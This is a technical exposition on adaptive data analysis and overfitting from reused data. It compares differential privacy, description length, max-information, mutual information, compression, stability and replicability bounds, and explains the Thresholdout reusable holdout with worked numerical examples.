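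This averaged stability adds up over adaptive steps, so the total for k answers is at most kt/n². It would be a poor definition of privacy, because an algorithm could satisfy it while protecting n − 1 people very well and exposing the last one completely. That exposure hardly matters for generalisation, because one point out of n barely affects an average.

With a million data points and 1,000 queries about classifiers that err on at most 1% of pictures, the theorem bounds the expected largest error by 0.44 percentage points. Because this bounds only the expected value, getting 95% confidence requires Markov's inequality, which multiplies the margin by 20, to 8.8 points. For the ordinary Gaussian mechanism with the same data and confidence, Jung and colleagues' formula guarantees an error of at most 5.3 points. The calibrated noise is probably much more accurate in practice, but the proof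 does not establish this at high confidence.

### A better analysis of plain noise

Shenfeld and Ligett (2023), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, close this gap and show that the noise does not need to be recalculated from the sample. If someone supplies an upper bound s² on the variance of the queries, ordinary Gaussian noise of a fixed size keeps all k answers within α of the truth with high probability, given about

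n ≈ √k · max( 1/α, s²/α² )

data points, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The analysis based on differential privacy has 1/α² in place of the maximum. For classifiers that err on 1% of pictures and a tolerance of one percentage point, the maximum is 100 and 1/α² is 10,000.

Their proof starts from the same place as Jung and colleagues' proof of the transfer theorem, the distance between a query's posterior mean, given the transcript, and its true average. For each possible data point x, let K(x) be the factor by which the transcript makes x more or less likely. The posterior mean is the population average of K(x)·q(x), and K has a population average of 1. Therefore

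posterior mean − true average = Cov( q(x), K(x) )

where Cov is the covariance over points x drawn from the population. A query overfits to the extent that it is large on just those points that the earlier answers have made more likely. The majority vote on random labels does this deliberately.

Differential privacy keeps the covariance small by forcing K(x) to stay close to 1 for every x. But the covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations of K and the query, so K only needs to be close to 1 at typical points, and it can vary more if the query varies little.

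To bound the typical size of K, Shenfeld and Ligett track how well the answers distinguish two samples S and S′. For Gaussian noise, each query contributes (q(S) − q(S′))²/(2σ²), and the contributions add up. The usual analysis replaces each difference with the largest possible one, 1/n. Keeping the actual differences also allows queries with no fixed range, such as a person's income, provided that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The usual analysis gives no guarantee for such queries.

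The method depends on a sensible bound on each query's variance. If the bound for one query is four times too high, the error of that answer doubles. If it is too low, that answer becomes more accurate but reveals more about the dataset, which makes later answers less accurate.

### Random subsamples in place of noise

An analyst may not need to add noise at all. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that results generalise if each one is computed on a small random subsample and has only a few possible values. If each of k adaptive queries uses w randomly chosen points and has r possible outputs, a sample of about

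n ≈ w·√(kr)

points ensures low bias. Using w fresh points for each query would take wk points.

To answer a statistical query, the mechanism draws points at random from the sample. Each drawn point x yields a vote of 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise, and the answer is the share of votes equal to 1. Every vote is a query with w = 1 and r = 2. About n/√k votes per answer are safe, so with a million data points and 10,000 queries, each answer can use 10,000 votes. The random choice of points then gives the answer a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Votes vary less for low-variance queries, so this noise shrinks with the query's standard deviation. Unlike the bound for calibrated noise, Blanc's guarantee for this mechanism holds with high probability, and the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

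The limit on the number of possible outputs, r, is essential. Publishing one randomly chosen sample point also uses a subsample of size 1, but r is then the number of possible data points. When that number is very large, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Differential privacy does not explain why one-bit votes are safe. If a query equals 0 on every point of S, the vote is never 1. If one point is replaced by a point where the query equals 1, the vote is 1 with probability 1/n. Because that probability was 0 before, δ must be at least 1/n whatever ε is, and the guarantee covers only about n votes. Feldman and Steinke's stability measure averages over which point is left out. The measure is about 1/n when the point where the query equals 1 is left out, but only one of the n points has this effect, so the average is about 1/n² and about n² votes are safe. Blanc's full proof leaves out half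 of the sample at a time, which handles larger subsamples better.

Blanc's result also covers analyses that use no deliberate protective mechanism. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, already computes each step from a random batch of data, although the theorem applies only if each step's output is also limited to a small number of possible values. Subsampling also works for answers to questions such as "which of these five treatments looks best?", where it is unclear how to add noise. It is fast because each answer uses only a fraction of the sample.

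### Answers that need not match the sample

All these refinements keep the factor √k/α² for queries with high variance. Two papers from November 2026 reduce it. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) replaces √k with the γ₂ norm of the queries. This norm is never more than √k and can be much smaller when the queries are closely related, for example when an analyst asks what share of people earn less than each of many income thresholds.

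Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, improve the rate for arbitrary queries. Their mechanism needs only about

√k/α + 1/α²

data points, up to logarithmic factors, and they have verified the proof in Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics. For 10,000 queries and an error of one percentage point, this is 20,000 where √k/α² is a million. The logarithmic factors may be large, so the comparison does not yet show at what sample size the new mechanism overtakes the old one. If k is at most 1/α², the total is of the same order as for a single query.

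The extra factor of 1/α arises because the Gaussian mechanism's answers follow the empirical averages. When queries are adaptive, these averages can drift from the true ones by about ε, so ε must be as small as α, and a small ε requires a lot of noise. Gribelyuk and colleagues let ε be much larger and correct the drift.

They can do so because one set of weights on the sample points would correct the drift in all k queries, bringing their weighted averages back to the true values. Each weight would undo the transcript's small effect on that point's probability. Nobody can compute these ideal weights without knowing the population, but they are nearly equal, so a mechanism that starts with equal weights needs to adjust them only slightly.

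The mechanism approaches the ideal weights by trial and error. It divides the sample into blocks and answers from the first, using a weighted average. A private test compares this prediction with the next block's prediction, with very little privacy loss when the two agree. When they disagree, the mechanism adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer together. Each correction reduces the distance to the ideal weights by a fixed amount, which limits the number of corrections.

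A single reference block would need too much data to remain reliable through all these corrections. Gribelyuk and colleagues therefore check the second block against a third, and so on through about log(1/α) blocks. Each block needs about a quarter as many corrections as the one before, so the mechanism can protect it with a smaller ε without using more data. The last block always keeps equal weights, and it is used in so few corrections that its plain averages remain accurate. Only the first block has to release k numerical answers. Its ε need not shrink with α, so this requires about √k/α data points.

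## Other measures that compose: description length, information and weaker stability

Noise limits how much any single data point can affect the answers. A mechanism can instead limit how much the answers reveal about the sample as a whole. In the majority-vote attack, the analyst learns 1,000 useful bits, so the union bound over the possible final votes gave a margin of 18.7 points. An analyst who learns fewer bits can reach fewer final queries, so the union bound gives a smaller margin.

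### Counting the possible answers

Suppose the answers so far can take at most 2^b different values, so that b bits are enough to write them down. After seeing a value y, the analyst takes a next step that would be misleading on a set of samples R(y). Dwork and colleagues prove that if a random sample falls into R(y) with probability at most β for every y, then the next step is misleading on the actual sample with probability at most 2^b·β.

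The proof is a union bound. If the answers are y and the next step is misleading, the sample lies in R(y), which is one of the 2^b sets. Each set is fixed before anyone draws the sample and has probability at most β, so the probability that the sample lies in any of them is at most 2^b·β.

This argument doesn't assume that the data points are independent, so it holds for any distribution over datasets. It also holds for a chain of adaptive steps. If one step has 2^b possible outputs and the next has 2^c, the pair has at most 2^(b+c), so the numbers of bits add. Once any random choices it uses are fixed, further computation on the answers cannot increase the number of possible values.

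For a statistical query, Hoeffding's inequality gives β = 2·exp(−2nα²). With confidence 1 − δ, the next query's empirical average is therefore within

√( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

of its true average.

Suppose the laboratory with 10,000 test points reports only whether each new classifier beats the best one so far by at least a point. The analyst submits 101 classifiers, choosing each based on the earlier answers. The j-th classifier depends on j−1 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2^(j−1) possibilities for it, and 2^101 − 1 possibilities in total. Covering all of them at 95% confidence gives a margin of 6.1 points for every classifier submitted, compared with 20.5 points for sample splitting. If the laboratory reported exact scores, each score would carry up to 13.3 bits, and the margin for the last classifier would be 21.5 points.

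If every answer takes a full bit to describe, the required sample still grows in proportion to the number of queries, as with sample splitting. The required sample is smaller when most answers are predictable, because the full list then takes fewer bits to describe. For example, a list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers takes only about 78 bits if at most ten of them are "no". SparseValidate, one of Dwork and colleagues' procedures for reusing a holdout set, is based on this observation.

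Description length and differential privacy restrict different things. One bit can reveal whether a particular person is in the sample, which differential privacy forbids, while a noisy average may be differentially private even if it has infinitely many digits. Counting bits also works for yes-or-no questions that have no useful sensitivity bound, such as whether a p-value is below 5% or whether a variable-selection method picks mostly the same variables on the holdout set as on the training set.

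### Max-information

An analyst might select variables with a differentially private algorithm and then ask ten yes-or-no questions about the result. To cover such mixtures, Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure called max-information. The max-information between a random sample S and an output Y is the smallest k such that, for every possible sample s and output y,

Pr[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2^k · Pr[S = s]

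Seeing the output therefore makes no sample more than 2^k times as likely as before. The approximate form allows rare exceptions. The β-approximate max-information is at most k if, for every set O of pairs of samples and outputs,

Pr[(S, Y) ∈ O] ≤ 2^k · Pr[(S′, Y) ∈ O] + β

where S′ is a fresh sample drawn independently of Y. An algorithm has β-approximate max-information k if this holds for every distribution of S, including distributions with dependent data points.

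The inequality bounds the harm from reuse when O is the set of pairs in which the output is misleading on the sample. If the output would be misleading on a fresh sample with probability at most γ, it is misleading on the actual sample with probability at most 2^k·γ + β.

The bound applies directly to significance tests. The transfer theorem for low-sensitivity queries doesn't cover these, because changing one data point can change a p-value a lot. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses the bound to correct the significance threshold. If an algorithm with β-approximate max-information k selects the test, the analyst can keep the probability of a false positive at or below 5% by rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at most (0.05 − β)/2^k.

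Post-processing cannot increase max-information. Composition is simple to prove in the exact case. Suppose the first algorithm has max-information k₁ and outputs y, and the second has max-information k₂ and outputs z. After y, the analyst's beliefs about the sample follow the posterior distribution given y. The second algorithm's guarantee covers this distribution too, so

Pr[S = s | y, z] ≤ 2^k₂ · Pr[S = s | y] ≤ 2^(k₁+k₂) · Pr[S = s]

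For the approximate form, Dwork and colleagues show that the k's and the β's each add. The first inequality relies on the second algorithm's guarantee holding for every distribution, because data points that were originally independent may not be independent once the analyst has seen y. For example, once someone reveals that two independent coin tosses match, each toss determines the other.

Both earlier routes lead to bounds on max-information:

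- **Description length.** An algorithm with at most 2^b possible outputs has β-approximate max-information at most b + log₂(1/β). To see this, call an output bad if some sample makes it at least 2^b/β times as likely as it is overall. No probability exceeds 1, so each bad output has an overall probability of at most β/2^b, and all of them together at most β.
- **Pure differential privacy, any data.** The max-information is at most εn·log₂e. Two samples differ in at most n points, and replacing them one at a time changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε per step.
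- **Pure differential privacy, independent data points.** The β-approximate max-information is at most (ε²n/2 + ε·√(n·ln(2/β)/2))·log₂e. With independent points, the n small changes mostly cancel, so their total is usually of order ε√n instead of εn.

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 144 bits for arbitrary data and 4.6 bits for independent points. An analyst with independent data who uses the algorithm to choose a test must divide the 5% threshold by about 24, which lowers it to about 0.002. If the analyst also asks ten yes-or-no questions before choosing the test, a union bound over the 1,024 possible sets of answers lowers the threshold to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For dependent data, the 144-bit bound gives a threshold of about 10⁻⁴⁵ even without those questions, so the guarantee is useless at this sample size.

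Expressing everything as max-information can weaken the bounds. If counting outputs directly bounds a failure probability at one in a million, going through approximate max-information gives the weaker bound 2·√(10⁻⁶), or 0.2%. Smith avoids this loss with a related quantity, the expected log-distortion, which averages over the outputs the largest possible increase in a sample's probability. It is at most b for an algorithm with 2^b outputs and gives the bound 2^b·γ without an extra β.

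### Approximate differential privacy has to come first

The bounds above require δ = 0, so they miss the benefit of advanced composition, under which ε grows only like √k over k steps. Rogers and colleagues extend them to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For independent data points, ε up to 1/2 and δ below ε, they show that the approximate max-information is of order

ε²n + n·√(δ/ε)

with β equal to e^(−ε²n) plus a term of order n·√(δ/ε). With a small enough δ, an analyst can therefore run quadratically more adaptively chosen tests for the same correction to the p-values.

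This improves the rate, but the constants are large. In the proof, the bound on the average information from each data point is about 72ε² bits. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this totals 72 bits over the whole dataset, compared with 4.6 bits for pure differential privacy. For statistical queries, the result nearly recovers the transfer theorem of Bassily and colleagues, but with a worse failure probability.

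The restriction to independent data is unavoidable. Rogers and colleagues construct two algorithms, the first with a short output and the second (ε, δ)-differentially private, that together reveal the entire sample. The construction uses an error-correcting code, a set of strings that differ from one another in many positions. If each data point is one bit, the first algorithm can publish a few check digits that narrow the possible samples to such a set. The second algorithm finds the member closest to the sample and publishes it if the match is close enough. Replacing one data point rarely changes which member is closest, so this step is differentially private. But the sample is in the set, so the second algorithm publishes it exactly.

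The order of the steps therefore matters. If the (ε, δ)-differentially private computation comes first, while the data points are still independent, any sequence of algorithms with bounded max-information can follow it. If it comes later, its max-information bound may no longer apply. A step that satisfies pure differential privacy has a bound for every data distribution, so it can come anywhere in the sequence, although the bound is much weaker for dependent data. The order does not matter if every step is (ε, δ)-differentially private, because the composition theorem for differential privacy then applies to the whole sequence as a single differentially private algorithm.

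### Average information and rare disasters

The logarithm of Pr[S = s | Y = y]/Pr[S = s] measures how much observing the output y changes the probability of the sample s. Max-information is the largest value of this logarithm. The average of the logarithm over samples and outputs is the mutual information I(S; Y), the standard measure of dependence in information theory. Mutual information is never larger than max-information and is often much smaller.

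In *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), Daniel Russo and James Zou use mutual information to bound the bias of an adaptively chosen statistic. For a statistical query q that an analyst chooses after seeing Y, the bound is

| E[q(S)] − E[q(P)] | ≤ √( I(S; Y) / (2n) )

with I measured in natural units, of which one bit is 0.69. It follows from a general inequality: the average of any function f of S and Y is at most I(S; Y) plus the logarithm of the average that e^f would have if S and Y were independent. Set f = λ·(q(S) − q(P)). For a query chosen independently of the sample, the average of e^f is at most e^(λ²/(8n)), so the bias is at most I/λ + λ/(8n). Choosing the best λ gives the square root.

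With 10,000 data points, the estimate of an analyst who has learned 100 bits can have a bias of at most 5.9 percentage points. Russo and Zou also show that the total information learned over adaptive steps is the sum of what each step reveals beyond the earlier ones. An analyst can therefore set a limit on the total in advance, based on the dataset's size and the bias they can tolerate, and count the information in each answer towards it.

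Mutual information is a weak safeguard against rare, large errors because it is an average, which can be small even when a serious leak is fairly likely. Suppose the labels in a dataset are fair coin tosses, and an algorithm publishes the first 100 labels with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. The mutual information between its output and the dataset is 1% of 100 bits, or one bit. When the algorithm publishes the labels, the analyst can choose a test that rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the first 100 labels match the published list. That test has a p-value of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the analyst makes a false discovery 1% of the time. If the algorithm's only output were a single bit, the probability of a false discovery at that p-value would be at most 2 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

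According to bounds that Smith collects, if a test has false-positive probability γ on fresh data, that probability can rise to as much as (k + 1)/log₂(1/γ) after the analyst has learned k bits of mutual information. With one bit, keeping false positives at 5% requires a p-value below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². With one bit of exact max-information, a p-value threshold of 0.025 is enough. For statistical queries, the margin of error under a mutual-information bound grows like 1/√β as the allowed failure probability β shrinks, so making failures a hundred times rarer widens the margin tenfold.

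Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky (2017) applied the mutual-information bound to the gap between a learning algorithm's training loss and its population loss, and obtained high-probability versions under further restrictions. Mutual information can be infinite, for instance when an algorithm publishes one data point from a continuous population. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) replaces it with a quantity that is always finite. The sample is formed by drawing n pairs of points and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which point to include. The new measure is the information that the output gives about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs, which is at most n bits.

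### Results that depend on only a few sample points

Some algorithms reveal sample points exactly and are still safe to use. Suppose an analyst wants to learn an unknown cut-off, such as the highest income at which people qualify for a benefit, from a sample of incomes labelled "qualifies" or "doesn't qualify". A natural method returns the highest qualifying income in the sample. This method isn't differentially private and has infinitely many possible outputs, but a single sample point determines its output.

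Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, show that such compression schemes protect later steps. Suppose an algorithm's output depends only on m of the n sample points. If the positions of these m points were fixed in advance, the other n − m points would be a fresh sample relative to anything the analyst derived from the output. The positions actually depend on the data, but there are at most n^m ways to choose them, so the union bound covers every choice. The m selected points can shift an average by at most m/n. At 95% confidence the margin is therefore

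√( ln(40·n^m) / (2(n − m)) ) + m/n

For n = 10,000 it is 2.5 points when m = 1 and 7.0 points when m = 10. Over several adaptive steps, the numbers of selected points add up.

Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, also fit this description, because in d dimensions the final classifier depends on only d + 1 points. Cummings and colleagues also show that every class of functions that is learnable in the standard sense is learnable with this kind of protection, using only slightly more data. This is false for differential privacy, because no differentially private algorithm can learn a cut-off of the required form when there are infinitely many possible incomes.

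Differential privacy, short outputs and compression all ensure what Cummings and colleagues call robust generalisation. This means that, with high probability, nobody who sees the output can use it to find a query whose empirical average is far from its true average. The property survives post-processing by definition, but Nissim, Smith and colleagues showed in 2018 that it does not compose on its own. Even if two algorithms each generalise robustly, their combined outputs can still let an analyst overfit.

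### The weakest stability that is enough

Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, ask how weak a stability requirement can be and still guarantee adaptive generalisation. For a point picked at random from the sample, they compare its distribution before anyone sees the mechanism's answers, which is P, with its posterior distribution given the answers r. The stability loss ℓ(r) is the total probability that the answers add to the points they make more likely.

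This is the most an analyst could overfit after seeing r. For any query with values between 0 and 1, the posterior mean exceeds the true average by at most ℓ(r), and the query that equals 1 on those points and 0 elsewhere reaches this limit. The majority-vote attack overfits by 10 percentage points, so its 1,000 exact scores have a stability loss of at least 0.1.

A mechanism is (ε, δ)-locally statistically stable, or LSS, if for every set R of possible answers

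Pr[R] · (ℓ(R) − ε) ≤ δ

where ℓ(R) is the average loss over the answers in R. High losses may therefore occur, but only rarely. In particular, the loss exceeds 2ε with probability less than δ/ε. Unlike differential privacy, the definition averages over samples and data points, and it refers to a particular population.

For statistical queries, LSS and sample accuracy are together sufficient for population accuracy. If the whole interaction is (α/4, α²β/1200)-LSS and the answers are (α/8, αβ/300)-sample accurate, then the answers are also (α, β)-population accurate. The proof uses the monitor of Bassily and colleagues, which searches many interactions for the worst answer.

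LSS is also necessary, up to constants and one extra query. For α up to 0.1, any mechanism that keeps k + 1 answers within α of both the empirical and the true averages, with failure probability β in each case, must be (10α, β/(2α))-LSS on the first k. Otherwise an analyst could use the last query to ask about the points that the earlier answers made more likely, and that query's empirical and true averages would often be too far apart for one answer to be close to both. The argument requires answers close to the empirical averages, so it doesn't apply to a mechanism like that of Gribelyuk and colleagues, which deliberately moves its answers away from them.

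LSS is closed under post-processing, and it composes adaptively if each step is stable for every posterior distribution that the earlier answers could produce, not just for the original population. The loss of a whole transcript is at most the sum of the losses of its steps, so the ε's and δ's add up. If the average loss per step is much smaller than ε, the total over k steps grows only like √k.

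For example, suppose the data points are independent random bit strings, and a mechanism reports whether the number of ones in the first position, counted over the whole sample, is odd or even. This answer reveals nothing about any single point, so its stability loss is zero. The same is true if the count leaves out one point. But the two answers together reveal the first bit of the omitted point. An analyst can repeat this for each point and position to reconstruct the entire sample, even though each answer alone has zero loss.

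Ligett and Shenfeld prove that differential privacy on independent data, max-information, compression and the related notion of typical stability all imply LSS. LSS therefore gives a single explanation of why these methods work, but it hasn't yet led to new mechanisms. Ligett and Shenfeld's example mechanisms add the Laplace or Gaussian noise familiar from differential privacy.

### Getting the same answer from a new sample

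Replicability is a form of stability under a complete change of sample. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same population, using the same internal random choices, give identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ.

Rounding can achieve this for a statistical query. The algorithm rounds the empirical average to a grid with spacing α and a random starting point. The averages of two samples usually differ by about 1/√n, so the same grid rounds them to different values with probability about 1/(α√n). Reducing this probability to ρ takes about 1/(α²ρ²) data points.

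Replicability limits overfitting. If a replicable algorithm that outputs a query is run again on a fresh sample with the same random choices, it outputs the same query with probability at least 1 − ρ, and this second query is independent of the original sample. The probability that the first query overfits the original sample is therefore at most ρ more than for a query fixed in advance.

In *Replicable Composition*, Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026) determine how much data an algorithm needs to solve k problems replicably when each problem alone needs n points. The simple approach runs k replicable algorithms side by side. If each has a chance ρ of disagreement, these chances add up to kρ, so each must be reduced by a factor of k to keep the total at ρ. The required data grows like 1/ρ², so this approach needs about nk² points in total.

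If all k problems are known in advance, Banihashem and colleagues reduce this to about nk, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ρ. Their method has three steps:

1. It converts each algorithm to a perfectly generalising one. On most samples, the output distribution of such an algorithm is close to that of a simulator that knows the population but never sees the sample. Closeness has the same form as in differential privacy, with parameters ε and δ.
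2. It combines the k algorithms. The ε's grow only like √k, so each algorithm can use an ε of about 1/√k, and the conversion then costs about n/ε² = nk points.
3. It converts the combination back to a single replicable algorithm that coordinates its random choices across all k problems.

The last step requires knowing every problem at the start. If an adversary can choose each problem and its population after seeing the earlier answers, any replicable algorithm needs on the order of nk² points for k problems. The algorithm must fix each answer before the next problem arrives, so it cannot make the disagreements occur together, and the chance of at least one grows with each problem. For 100 problems, it needs about 10,000n points, compared with about 100n when the problems are all known in advance.

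In this lower bound, the algorithm receives fresh samples in every round rather than reusing a dataset, and a second run uses entirely new data. With fresh samples, as in sample splitting, accuracy alone would require only about nk points, even against an adaptive adversary. The extra factor of k comes from the requirement to reproduce every answer, so the bound does not contradict the √k rate of the Gaussian mechanism.

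Perfect generalisation composes adaptively on a single reused sample, even though max-information for independent data does not. Banihashem and colleagues correct an earlier proof of this and extend the result to steps with different parameters. They first bound the probability ratios for the simulator's outputs, which don't depend on the sample, and then transfer the bounds to the real algorithm. Differential privacy implies perfect generalisation, but Cummings and colleagues show that ε may have to increase by a factor of about √n.

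The table compares the notions over k adaptive steps.

| Notion | Closed under post-processing | Adaptive composition | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes; ε grows like √k if δ > 0 | Large errors are rare on independent data |
| Description length | Yes | Yes; bits add up | Covers any kind of error, on any data |
| Max-information for every distribution | Yes | Yes; k's and β's add up | Covers any kind of error, on any data |
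| Max-information for independent data only | Yes | Not in general | Covers any kind of error, on independent data |
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes; new information at each step adds up | Limits average bias; weak against rare errors |
| Compression | Yes | Yes; numbers of selected points add up | Large errors are rare for statistical queries on independent data |
| Robust generalisation | Yes | Not in general | Large errors are rare for statistical queries |
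| Local statistical stability | Yes | Yes, if each step is stable for every posterior | Sufficient for statistical queries, and nearly necessary, if answers match the sample |
| Perfect generalisation | Yes | Yes; ε grows like √k | Output is nearly independent of the sample |
| Replicability | Yes | With fresh samples each round, at a cost of about nk² points | Same output on a new sample with probability 1 − ρ |

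## The reusable holdout

Every mechanism so far answers all of the analyst's queries from the protected sample. An analyst who has split the data into a training set and a holdout set can estimate each answer from the training set, and only needs to know when that estimate is badly wrong. Dwork and colleagues designed the Thresholdout algorithm for this situation. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can access the holdout set only through Thresholdout. Hardt points out that using it requires no knowledge of differential privacy, because the analyst submits a model and receives a score as before.

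### Thresholdout step by step

Thresholdout needs a threshold T for the gap between training and holdout results, a noise scale σ, and a budget B, which is the number of holdout results it may release. It works as follows, with Laplace noise throughout:

1. Before the first query, it adds noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. When a query arrives, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it gives no answer.
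3. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. It adds fresh noise of scale 4σ to the noisy threshold. The result is the limit for this query.
5. If the gap between the two averages is within the limit, it returns the training average and leaves the budget unchanged.
6. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

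Suppose T is 4 percentage points, σ is 0.2 points and B is 2, and the analyst asks for the accuracy of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Gap | Limit | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.0% | 69.5% | 1.5 | 3.7 | 71.0% | 2 |
| B | 85.0% | 72.0% | 13.0 | 5.4 | 71.8% | 1 |
| C | 74.0% | 70.2% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 74.0% | 1 |

Thresholdout starts by drawing threshold noise of +0.3, which raises the threshold to 4.3 points. For classifier A, it draws fresh noise of −0.6, so the limit is 3.7 points. A's gap is smaller than this limit, so the analyst gets the training accuracy.

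For classifier B, the fresh noise is +1.1 and the limit is 5.4. The gap of 13 points exceeds the limit, so Thresholdout releases the holdout accuracy with noise of −0.2 added. It then draws new threshold noise of −0.5, which puts the threshold at 3.5.

For classifier C, the fresh noise is +0.9, which makes the limit 4.4 points. The training accuracy is only 3.8 points above the holdout accuracy, so Thresholdout gives the analyst the training accuracy. If the fresh noise had been −0.9, the limit would have been 2.6 points, and Thresholdout would have used its last unit of budget to give a more accurate answer.

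### Why agreement costs almost nothing

When the training and holdout averages agree, the analyst receives a number they could have computed themselves and learns only that the gap was within the limit. Thresholdout uses the *sparse vector technique*, borrowed from privacy research, to keep these one-bit disclosures about the holdout set from adding up, even over a million answers.

To see how, suppose someone replaces one of the n holdout points. Every holdout average changes by at most 1/n, and so does every gap. Now consider a run of 500 agreements followed by one disagreement. The run is nearly as likely on the new holdout set as on the old one, because two small shifts in the noise reproduce it:

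- **Raise the threshold noise by 1/n.** All 500 gaps that were within their limits are still within them, because no gap has grown by more than 1/n. The threshold noise has scale 2σ, so the shift changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)).
- **Lower the fresh noise for the last query by 2/n.** The threshold is now 1/n higher, and the last gap may be 1/n smaller, so this shift makes sure that the gap still exceeds its limit. The fresh noise has scale 4σ, so the factor is again at most e^(1/(2σn)).

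A single shift of the threshold covers every agreement in the run, so the whole run uses an ε of 1/(σn), however long it is. Releasing the noisy holdout average uses another 1/(σn), as in the ordinary Laplace mechanism. By basic composition, Thresholdout satisfies pure differential privacy with a total ε of 2B/(σn), which doesn't depend on the number of queries.

If 10,000 queries lead to ten disagreements, the total ε is 20/(σn). Answering all 10,000 with Laplace noise of scale σ would give 10,000/(σn), 500 times as much. For large budgets, advanced composition gives a smaller ε that grows like √B, but adds a small δ.

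### What the theorem guarantees

Let m be the total number of queries, τ the tolerated error and β the acceptable probability of failure. Call a query misleading if its training average is more than τ/2 from its true average. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth as long as fewer than B of the queries so far have been misleading. The holdout set must contain on the order of

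(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min( B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) )

points.

The proof sets T to 3τ/4 and allows at most τ/8 of error from the noise in the limit and at most τ/8 from the gap between the holdout and population averages. Only misleading queries use up the budget, because a query does so only when its training and holdout averages differ by more than the limit, which is at least 3τ/4 − τ/8 = 5τ/8. The holdout average is within τ/8 of the population average, so the training average must be at least τ/2 from the population average.

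The factor ln(m/β)/τ² is, up to a constant, the sample size that m queries fixed in advance would require. The logarithm appears because the largest noise value grows with the number of queries, so σ must shrink to keep all the values below τ/8. Adaptivity adds only the factor that depends on B, so the number of queries can be exponential in n, provided that B grows more slowly than n².

One reviewer of the paper could not reconcile this claim with the theorem as first submitted. In their reply, Dwork and colleagues explain that, up to logarithmic factors, the error grows like B^(1/4)/√n. A budget 16 times as large therefore doubles the error, and with a budget close to n² the error hardly shrinks as the holdout set grows. They also agree with another reviewer that keeping the error near 1/√n, the usual precision of a test set, requires a constant budget, however large the holdout set is.

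### Where the method falls short

Thresholdout stops answering when its budget is gone, and the analyst then needs a new holdout set. The budget runs out sooner when the training averages are often far from the holdout averages. A large neural network can often label its training set perfectly while making many mistakes on new data, so an analyst who submits one such network after another spends a unit of budget on each. The proof uses the training average only as a guess, so any other guess would do, such as the average on a second dataset set aside for this purpose. If only overestimates matter, a one-sided version of the algorithm spends budget only when the training average is too high.

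The threshold also limits precision. If T is 4 points, the analyst usually can't use Thresholdout to find out whether a 1-point improvement on the training set is real. With a lower T, chance differences between the two sets exceed T more often, which uses up the budget.

The most serious practical problem is the size of the constants. Written out, the condition for small budgets is

n ≥ 1,536 · B · ln(4m/β)/τ²

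With 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to 6.9 million holdout examples per unit of budget. Sample splitting would need 2.1 million in total. Thresholdout needs fewer examples than sample splitting only if there are more than about 3,200 queries per unit of budget.

The slower growth in B doesn't help at realistic sizes. The √B version has a much larger constant, so it gives the smaller requirement only for budgets above about 25,000. It relies on an early transfer theorem that allows a gap of 13ε between sample and population. With a gap close to ε, as in the later theorem of Jung and colleagues, that threshold would fall to around 150.

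De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, make the same objection. They calculate that Thresholdout needs about 3.7 million holdout points to answer ten queries with a budget of one. (They give the tolerated error as 0.5, but their arithmetic uses 0.05.) Sample splitting would need about 10,600. They also object that the analyst must choose m and B in advance.

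Their alternative, RadaBound, returns exact holdout averages and stops when it can no longer certify their accuracy. It decides when to stop by estimating the Rademacher complexity of the queries so far, a measure of how closely the best-fitting query matches random signs. In simulations with 4,000 holdout points and 500 features, RadaBound stopped before the error exceeded the tolerance.

RadaBound's guarantee can't hold against every analyst, though. With 10,000 test examples, the majority vote of 1,000 random classifiers scores 10 percentage points above its true accuracy. The complexity of those 1,001 classifiers is low enough for RadaBound to certify all the scores to within 7 percentage points. Like the Bonferroni correction, the complexity estimate leaves out the classifiers the analyst would have tested if earlier scores had been different.

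### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a version of Freedman's experiment with a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points. Each point had 10,000 attributes, which were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a label of 1 or −1 chosen by a fair coin toss. No classifier could have a true accuracy other than 50%. The simulated analyst did the following:

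1. Compute each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of the chance error.
3. Of these, select the k attributes with the largest training correlations.
4. Reverse the sign of each selected attribute that has a negative correlation, add them all up, and predict the label from the sign of the sum.

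With k = 500, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, averaged over 100 runs. It scored about the same on the training set but about 50% on fresh data, even though the procedure looks careful because it uses the holdout set to confirm every attribute.

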